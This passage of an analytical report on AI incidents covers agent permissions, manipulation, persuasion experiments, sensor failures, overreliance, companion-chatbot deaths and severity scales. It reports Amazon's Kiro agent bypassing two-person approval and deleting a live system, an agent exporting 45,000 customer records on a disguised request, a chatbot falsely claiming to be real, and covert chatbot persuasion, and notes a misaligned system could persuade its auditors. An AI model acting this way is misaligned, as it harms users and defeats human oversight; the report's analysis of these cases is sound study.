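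The accidents with coding agents depended more on permissions than on capability. Anyone with the PocketOS token could have deleted the database without much skill. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It then deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Greater capability probably contributed indirectly, since companies are more willing to give this kind of access to agents that usually do good work.

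Hoffmann's claim therefore still fairly describes the incidents recorded by October 2025, but it applies poorly to break-ins by agents, where capability limits what can happen. She uses the claim to criticise policies that judge a system's danger by its general capability or the computing power behind it. A rule covering only the most capable models would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not to ShotSpotter or the algorithm in Arkansas.

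## Manipulation, sensor failure and overreliance

People can deceive an AI system, a sensor can give it a wrong reading, and its users can trust it more than they should. These causes fall into different categories in the schemes for classifying AI failures. Hoffmann, for example, puts campaigns of false reports under misuse and inattentive drivers under failures of human oversight. A bad sensor reading would presumably come under AI failure.

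### People who manipulate systems

People *manipulate* a system when they choose its inputs to make it do something its developer and deployer don't want. The system doesn't have to malfunction. TikTok's software, for example, sometimes removes a post automatically after enough users flag it, whether or not the post breaks a rule. Hoffmann recounts that right-wing trolls exploited this by flagging videos from influencers from minority groups. The software presumably counted the flags correctly, but it treated an organised campaign like many separate complaints.

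Winning an appeal doesn't fully undo the harm. TikTok's penalties get harsher the more often other users flag a creator's posts, even if its reviewers find that a video broke no rule. The harshest penalty is deletion of the account.

The trolls used a button that is open to everyone, so this isn't hacking. A user who flags a video by honest mistake gives the software exactly the same input without manipulating it. Only the users' intentions differ, which makes this kind of manipulation hard to filter out automatically.

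Manipulators can also exploit a gap in the data. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens as a Jewish baby product that does not exist, and Google's image search put those pictures at the top of the results for that product. The search software matches the words in a query with the words near a picture, and there were no genuine pictures of the product to show instead.

AI agents give manipulators more opportunities because they can act on requests written in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. No step required a person's approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. In a milder case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers talked it into price cuts and free goods, until the business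 went broke. Haggling with a human shopkeeper wouldn't count as manipulation, but this arguably does, because the customers were exploiting a weakness that few shopkeepers have.

### Systems that persuade people

Manipulation can also mean that a system changes what a person believes or does by bypassing their judgement, for example by lying or by concealing that it is trying to influence them. Open argument, which people can weigh and reject, is *persuasion*.

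In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions, citing a company statement. The attempt was clumsy and people noticed it. A subtler one might do more damage, so it matters how much chatbots can change people's opinions.

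*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human experts had an incentive to be persuasive, since the best of them could win £1,000.

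| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers think its advantage came from the quantity of information it gave, because it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

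In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among the people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

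The result also holds against other human-made persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The people in those experiments discussed politics because researchers had paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied whether a chatbot could persuade people in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

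In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. For support of a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

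Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. This was after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. To see whether rarity explains everything, one can divide the average effect by the extra share of people who received an argument because of the instructions, which was 51 percentage points:

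0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instructions affected only people who received an argument. Even for them, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation, so the rarity of arguments can't fully explain the difference. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

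Users in the covert group also seem to have sensed something was wrong, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed users harder would risk losing customers, and outsiders could catch it by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

The experiment may still underestimate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

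None of these experiments measured harm. Someone who changes their mind about basic income after hearing good arguments isn't worse off, and a donation to Save the Children is presumably a good thing. To classify persuasion as an AI incident, somebody would have to show that it led to harm, such as a patient giving up a treatment because of a false claim. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, which makes such cases easier to imagine but doesn't show how often they occur. The participants were also consenting adults discussing policies or a charity, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a teenager who confides in it every night for months.

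### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In systems that act in the physical world, people use "sensor failure" for faults that need different repairs. The sensor may give a wrong reading, the software may misinterpret a correct one, or the software may interpret the reading correctly and then do the wrong thing. Replacing the sensor helps only in the first case. Ezell and colleagues divide the cognitive errors of AI agents in a similar way.

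Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The chain of events began when a repair firm in Florida miscalibrated an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. US regulators later revoked the firm's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Mechanics fitted the sensor the day before the crash and did not notice that it was 21 degrees out of alignment, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings reported in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

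The plane's next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, was a near miss. Warnings went off shortly after take-off, and the crew regained control with the help of a third pilot who happened to be on board. But they did not fully record the problem in the plane's log. The investigators' report, in an extract from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, lists this omission as a contributing factor, because neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew had the information.

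On the following flight, the bad reading triggered MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushes the nose down when the angle of attack seems too high. The plane had a sensor on each side, and their readings differed by about 20 degrees, but Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on only one of them. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes this design among the nine contributing factors in the official report. The flight manual and the crew's training did not mention MCAS. The pilots had to deal with repeated nose-down commands, several alarms and radio traffic all at once, and lost control.

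Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than its right. According to passages quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, Ethiopian investigators concluded that the most probable cause was again MCAS pushing the nose down because of a false reading.

In these crashes, the design gave too much weight to a single sensor. Overreliance by the pilots doesn't explain them, since the Lion Air crew kept trying to counteract the software until the end.

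MCAS was probably not an AI system, because it followed fixed rules. The AI Incident Database lists the crashes, although its annotators could not tell whether MCAS used machine learning. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) has a software-generated label that calls MCAS AI because it makes automated decisions based on sensor data, a definition broad enough to include thermostats. The crashes still help explain AI failures, because a trained model that relied on one faulty sensor could fail in much the same way.

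### Correct readings in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car combined radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser light (WNYC, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019), and these sensors were not the problem.

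The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it misinterpreted what it detected and never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

The system then failed to act. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one without braking harder than it was allowed to. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to do that. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

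The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car approached at 45 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road stops it in roughly 30 metres. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

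The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. They also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. People who read only the probable cause could easily conclude that the software worked.

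Such distinctions are harder to make for more recent cases. The Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed construction zones in 2026 may have failed to detect the cones and signs, detected them but classified the lane as open, or recognised the closure and chosen a bad way around it. Waymo's engineers can check the cars' records, but the short descriptions in incident databases rarely show which of these happened. Driver inattention could not have contributed, because the cars had no drivers.

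### Overreliance and the English test

*Overreliance* means trusting an AI system's output more than its reliability warrants. Relying too little on a good system also leads to worse decisions. *Automation bias*, the tendency to see a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, can cause overreliance. A related tendency is *anchoring*, in which people start from the machine's answer and don't move far from it.

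Hoffmann gives the example of an English test that immigrants to Britain took to prove their language skills. The testing organisation, ETS, suspected that some candidates had sent other people to take the test for them, so it used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several recordings. If the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

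Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers classified more than half of these tests as invalid and the rest as questionable. ETS passed the list of invalid tests to the British government, which cancelled visas and began deportations.

A flag that applies to nearly everyone contains almost no information. Suppose that 20% of the candidates had really cheated, and that the software caught every one of them. Among 100 recordings there would be 97 flags, 20 of them correct, so the chance that a flagged candidate had cheated would be

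20 / 97 ≈ 20.6%,

compared with 20% before anyone ran the software. This is the best case. If the software missed some of the cheats, a flag would mean even less.

Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the reviewers. That is plausible, but it is an inference, and it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. People who can't judge a recording themselves may go along with the software only because they have no other basis for a decision.

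People sometimes follow a machine's advice without trusting it. NarxCare, a tool used in the United States, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. In many states doctors must consult the system before they prescribe certain drugs, and in some states police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences may therefore follow a score they think is wrong, and patients with severe pain have struggled to get their medicine. Warning these doctors about automation bias would do little good, because they are responding to the threat of punishment.

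### Drivers who stop watching

Automation bias affects the judgements people make, whereas *loss of vigilance* means they stop paying attention and make no judgement. Investigators also call this automation complacency. The NTSB described the Uber operator's long distraction as a typical effect of it.

Overreliance tends to develop when a system works well. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the Autopilot driver-assistance system for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Months of safe driving may have seemed to him good evidence that the warnings didn't matter.

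Driver-assistance systems sometimes return control too late for the driver to prevent a crash. According to Hoffmann, the US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the system did this less than one second before impact. At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres in a second, and a surprised driver may need more than a second just to reach the brake.

In principle, drivers were responsible for watching the road all along and could have acted before these late handovers. But a warning that comes only in the last second is useless, and the regulator concluded that manufacturers' poor design choices were partly to blame for drivers' complacency. People are bad at watching a machine for long periods while doing nothing, so a design that requires this will sometimes fail even with conscientious drivers.

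### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Nearly all the cases of dependency that Wang and colleagues found involved systems with low autonomy. People can become dependent on a chatbot that can only talk.

A 14-year-old boy began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became intensely attached to one of its characters. He grew more isolated from his family and friends, although his mother tried to limit his use, and he died by suicide in February 2024. A lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had been "fueling his obsessive attachment" and had played a part in his death. Wang and colleagues report the chatbot's role as an allegation.

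The same caution applies to a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character in the Chai app. According to public accounts, the chatbot reinforced his anxiety about the climate and encouraged him to sacrifice himself. If these accounts are accurate, its messages were dangerous regardless of his circumstances, but the accounts don't establish that he would have lived without them. People may turn to chatbots because they are distressed, so heavy use before a death can be a symptom as well as a cause. An investigator would need the full conversations and some knowledge of the person's health and circumstances, and news reports rarely contain both. The AIID can still list such cases as alleged harms.

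In a third fatal case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to travel there. This was overreliance, because he trusted a false statement and acted on it. The statement also fits the definition of manipulation, whether or not anyone at the company intended to deceive him.

A person can be attached to a chatbot without overrelying on it. They can love it while knowing that it is software and often wrong, just as a reader can grieve for a character in a novel. Overreliance begins when the person accepts the chatbot's judgement on something it can't judge reliably, such as whether life is worth living. Wang and colleagues put emotional and cognitive dependency into one category, which makes sense for counting incidents that develop over a long time, but separating them seems better for prevention.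 A reminder that the chatbot makes mistakes might help with overreliance, but it would do little for someone who understands what the chatbot is and can't bear to be without it.

Neither of the large persuasion experiments can settle the question of cause. Covert remarks about basic income had little effect on chatbot users over eight weeks, but those users had come for practical help, not company.

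### How the causes combine

Several failures combined to cause Herzberg's death. The software misinterpreted what its sensors had detected, its design ruled out emergency braking, and the operator had stopped watching. If any of these had been different, Herzberg might have survived. The failures were connected, because Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits, while a car that mostly drove itself made it easy for the operator to look away.

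An attacker could add manipulation to this combination. Hoffmann mentions experiments in which flaws in Tesla's Autopilot made it possible to steer a car into the oncoming lane. Suppose someone tampered with road markings so that a camera recorded them correctly but the software mistook them for the edge of the lane. An alert driver would probably correct the car's course, but one who touches the wheel 1% of the time might not.

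The usual remedy for an unreliable system is to have a person check its output, or two people if the decision is important. A second reviewer helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10% of the flags against innocent people, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm the same flag in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). But if both start from the software's flag and lean towards accepting it for the same reasons, they may both be wrong in almost 10% of cases, and the second review will make the decision look much safer than it is.

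Approval steps for agents have a similar weakness. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a working day and one request a month is harmful, the reviewer has to spot one harmful request among about 4,000. Wang and colleagues warn that reviewers can gradually start approving requests without checking them. The approval step can also be missing at the one point where it matters.

Having the system explain its answers may not help reviewers, since Hoffmann reports that explanations have made overreliance worse in some studies. The persuasion experiments suggest a possible reason, although they tested political opinions and not the work of reviewers. If people respond to the number of claims more than to their accuracy, a wrong answer with six specific reasons may be more convincing than a wrong answer alone. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a misaligned system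 could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably solve this either. In research that Hoffmann cites, people who knew less about AI relied on it more, but those who knew more tended to distrust it too much, and their decisions became less accurate.

The software flagged nearly all the recordings from the English test, and it seems that nobody noticed this warning sign. A reviewer who listens to one recording can't see it, but anyone who added up the results would have seen it at once, without any skill in comparing voices.

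## How severity is measured and when an incident is a disaster

*Severity* means how bad the harm from one incident is, on a stated scale, so it depends on the scale and on what counts as one incident. For example, the British government cancelled thousands of visas after voice software and its reviewers had classified English tests as invalid. An honest student could lose a degree and a home as a result. Someone might rate one student's losses as an incident, or rate the whole programme as one incident affecting thousands of people, and the two ratings would be very different.

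### The OECD's three steps

The OECD distinguishes incidents, serious incidents and disasters. Under Perset and Aranda's draft definitions, a *serious AI incident* involves a graver form of one of the four harms that make an event an incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious damage to property, a community or the environment.

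An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that also disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope.

Death is the only clear threshold among these. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe was a serious incident, whatever its causes. Angela Lipps's months in custody were probably a serious violation of her rights, but Choudhury's ten hours are harder to classify, and Perset and Aranda leave such decisions to each jurisdiction. The word "irreversible" also excludes many incidents. Amazon's Kiro agent took down a cloud service for 13 hours, but the outage doesn't meet the infrastructure condition because the service was restored. It could qualify only through the damage to the businesses it interrupted.

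### MIT's five levels

MIT's AI Incident Tracker has a finer scale. A language model rates each entry in the AIID for 13 kinds of harm, each on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the categories are based on CSET's work. MIT added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which is roughly damage to people's ability to know what is true.

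The research group MIT FutureTech asked experts to forecast harm from AI up to 2030 and gave them detailed thresholds for the ten original categories. This table covers four of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to limited restrictions | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
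| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
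| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The levels are wide. One death and 99 deaths get the same physical rating, and level 4 covers both a plane crash and a war. The financial column also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion has no level.

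The numbers only rank severity, so level 4 doesn't mean twice as bad as level 2. They also can't be compared across categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explicitly does not treat the same level in two categories as equal, which seems right because level 2 can mean a $10,000 loss or a severe injury. Averaging an incident's ratings would therefore make little sense. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest applicable level instead, which has the drawback that an incident with five kinds of level 3 harm scores no higher than an incident with one.

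### How many incidents reach each level

The MIT AI Risk Initiative displays severity in a filterable interactive chart rather than a table of totals. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial loss, 1,166 (78%) were at level 1 and 10 (0.7%) were at level 5. The other 322 were at the levels in between or were rated zero.

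The 1,166 incidents at level 1 include both small financial losses and incidents with no reported financial loss. A chatbot's racist remark is in this group because it cost nobody any money.

Under MIT FutureTech's thresholds, each of the 10 incidents at level 5 would be an economic collapse that cost at least $100 billion, and ten collapses that large would have been widely noticed. The tracker may use lower thresholds for financial loss than the survey did, or the software may have overrated these incidents. The tracker's ratings of physical harm fit the survey's thresholds better. For example, it gave level 2 to an accident that hurt warehouse workers and level 4 to the 737 MAX crashes.

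Giudici and colleagues also calculate how concentrated the ratings are for each kind of harm. Environmental harm comes out highest, and they suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer examination. But their index is high whenever nearly all incidents have the same rating. By their formula, it would reach about 0.462 if every incident had exactly the same rating, and environmental harm scores 0.461. The shared rating is almost certainly level 1. In an earlier version of the tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* describes, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above negligible. So the high score mostly reflects how rarely environmental damage appears in the records. (Giudici and colleagues do warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity.)

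Reports of the more severe incidents are increasing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of incidents rated moderate or high in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

### The first ratings, by hand

Before MIT's tracker existed, CSET's annotators gave about a hundred early AIID entries a single overall severity grade. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe, with 16 unclear. The page shows only the five most common grades, so it may omit incidents graded "critical", the highest grade.

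The annotators therefore judged almost half of the incidents to be trivial. But the grades are hard to interpret because they also covered harm that nearly happened. An incident was "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were, so a near miss could get the same grade as a death. In 44 of the 100 cases, the annotators could not tell whether there had been harm or only a near miss.

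They also seem to have applied the grades unevenly. Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, but only six were graded severe and at most one critical, so at least one fatal incident must have received a lower grade or "unclear". CSET's published charts for the second edition of its scheme no longer include an overall grade.

### Whether two people choose the same level

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on 10 incidents. Each rated 10 kinds of harm per incident, which made 100 pairs of ratings. MIT measured their agreement with a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The penalty is 1 if the reviewers choose levels 1 and 2, and 9 if they choose levels 1 and 4.

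The reviewers' agreement with each other scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is conventionally considered only "fair". Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, though that is a low standard. In Mylius's earlier spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's.

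Errors like these barely change the number of incidents in a large group, but they can account for most of a small one. If no incident belonged at level 5 and the software put one in 150 there, level 5 would still contain ten incidents.

### What makes an incident a disaster

MIT's levels measure the harm, while the OECD's definition of a disaster compares the harm with people's ability to deal with it. The definition has four parts, and people can disagree about each one.

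An incident is a disaster only if it disrupts "the functioning of a community or a society", so that people can no longer get what they normally rely on one another for, such as medical treatment or drinking water. A large number of deaths isn't enough. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, but societies keep functioning, and hardly anyone calls these deaths a disaster.

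In Perset and Aranda's notes, a *community* is a group of people who live in the same place or have "a particular characteristic or activity in common". Welfare recipients could therefore be a community, as could dual nationals.

Under the OECD's definition, the disruption "may test or exceed" the community's capacity to cope with its own resources. Harm exceeds that capacity only if the community needs outside help, but any serious emergency would test it. The word "may" weakens the condition further, since it could mean that coping doesn't have to be difficult at all. The OECD based its definition partly on one from the United Nations' disaster office, which puts the sentence about coping in an explanatory note and not in the definition itself. The OECD turned this description of what disasters are often like into a requirement without making it any stricter.

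Finally, the effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting, so there is no minimum size or number of victims. Relief organisations use the word "disaster" in the same way. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2026) reports that disasters between 2020 and 2024 killed over 270,000 people and affected nearly 700 million. That is about 2,600 people affected for each death, so a death toll is a poor measure of whether an event was a disaster.

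The same damage can be a disaster in one place and not in another, because the definition includes capacity to cope. Suppose AI software controlling a water plant fails and leaves 10,000 people without drinking water for a week. In a metropolitan area of five million, that is one person in 500, and neighbouring plants and a fleet of tankers can supply them. On an island with 10,000 inhabitants and one plant, everyone loses their drinking water, and replacement water has to come by ship. MIT's scale would probably rate both failures by the extent of the disruption, but only the island's failure is clearly an AI disaster under the definition.

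Even the city's case could change if someone treated the affected district as the community, because the district can't supply itself either. The choice of boundary has a good deal of influence on whether an incident counts as a disaster.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In December 2020, the Dutch parliamentary report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law in the childcare benefits scandal. An estimated 26,000 or so parents were thought at the time to have been wronged between roughly 2005 and 2019, and more than 30,000 victims have since been recognised. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, which comes to at least €780 million for 26,000 parents.

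If AI led to this, it was plainly a serious incident. The tax authority's risk model scored applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. But much of the damage came from a rule about repayment. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, so parents who could not account for a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands.

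The rule would also have ruined families if officials had picked them at random. The model had more effect on which families suffered than on how much they suffered, and it made people with a second nationality more likely to be among them. Amnesty International dates the model to 2013, several years after the harsh treatment began. One of the best-known groups of cases started with a fraud team's investigation of a childminding agency. The OECD's definition includes harm that AI leads to "indirectly", so the scandal still qualifies, but nobody can say what share of the 26,000 cases resulted from the model.

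Whether the scandal was a disaster depends on which community is considered. The country as a whole continued to function. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but it stayed on as a caretaker, and an election was due in March anyway. The case for calling it a disaster is much stronger for the affected families, who lost homes and jobs and could not fix the problem with their own resources. The state needed years to compensate them. If these families count as a community, which Perset and Aranda's notes seem to allow, what happened to them seems to meet every part of the definition.

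### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran from 2015 until November 2019. Computers took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The yearly total is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The person had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 each fortnight. The government then sent a debt notice and left the recipient to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

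In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

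Robodebt caused serious harm, but it is doubtful whether it counts as AI. Dividing a number by 26 involves no learning and hardly any inference, and a clerk using the same method would have made the same mistake, only more slowly. The AIID, which defines AI broadly, still lists the case. Someone who excludes the 737 MAX because its software followed fixed rules should exclude Robodebt too.

It is also harder to call a disaster than the Dutch scandal. It affected far more people, but the typical debt was smaller, and the Australian state could repay the money once it admitted the mistake. Some individuals could not cope at all, but it is much less clear whether a community of welfare recipients stopped functioning.

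### Adding up small harms

Robodebt does show how much a severity rating can depend on the unit. The A$751 million comes to about A$1,970 for each person who paid. Under MIT FutureTech's thresholds, a loss of that size is "negligible", while the total is "severe", three levels higher. ("Negligible" is an odd word for A$1,970 when the person lives on benefits.)

Perset and Aranda write that they chose the words "series of events" because smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They are writing about serious incidents, but a disaster is a kind of serious incident, so accumulated harm can in principle become a disaster too.

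MIT's scale rates one entry at a time, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. This limitation depends partly on how editors divide events into entries. The AIID has a single entry for the Dutch scandal, so the software can take all the families into account. If the editors had created 26,000 entries, it would have rated each family's loss separately, and no higher than "substantial" unless the facts of that family's case were extraordinary.

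Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the problem using ten cases, mostly real incidents. They had designed an eight-step procedure for deciding which incidents to refer for international coordination. One step combines incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. In one case, thousands of users who had no contact with one another used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate level 2 or 3.

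In one passage they rate the images together at level 4 or 5, but in another they keep the case at level 3 in every category, because the scale had no good description for distress or loss of dignity. The case had several level 3 ratings, and the scale had no way to combine them. Their test used the scale's quantified descriptions. MIT has since added categories for psychological harm and the sexual abuse of children, which should help with cases like this one.

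Some harms never appear as separate events. Gomez and colleagues call these *standing conditions*, and their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This estimate includes many people who would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use chatbots.

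Gomez and colleagues propose tracking such figures and raising an alarm when they increase abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This is a sensible way to notice that something has gone wrong, but it would not show whether the result is a disaster, because 500,000 people scattered across the world may suffer badly without any community breaking down.

Cases also need something in common before people add them together, and a shared system or policy seems to be the minimum. The Dutch cases shared the tax authority's rules, and the Robodebt cases shared a formula. All the wrong answers that chatbots have ever given would make an enormous total, but they have no common cause or remedy.

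### Wars and earthquakes

Military targeting poses another difficulty because the harm is intended. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Another system, The Gospel, reportedly suggested buildings to attack. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described its software as a tool for analysts.

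The war in Gaza was a disaster because it disrupted a whole society far beyond its capacity to cope. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers any use of an AI system that leads to harm, so intentional harm counts. Gomez and colleagues' procedure also disregards intention, but it excludes Lavender and The Gospel, the Israeli military's AI targeting systems, at an early step because it follows existing legal exemptions for military systems. A record built this way could look complete even if it omitted the deadliest uses of AI.

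It is unclear how much of the harm the software caused, because Israel would have bombed Gaza without it, perhaps with fewer or different targets. It is not publicly known how many people died in strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

The same question arises when no one intends harm, as in the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people there, and Google's alert system failed to send urgent warnings to millions. Proper warnings might have saved some of the people who died. It seems reasonable to call this an AI incident within a disaster and to reserve "AI disaster" for cases where the AI system accounts for much of the disruption. The OECD's wording does not make this distinction, since "indirectly leads" could cover both.

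### Whether there has been an AI disaster

People who say that no AI disaster has happened usually seem to mean a sudden failure that overwhelms a town or a country. As far as public records show, no machine-learning system has caused one by itself. The Dutch scandal took years, Robodebt barely involved AI, and in Gaza people were using the software to fight a war.

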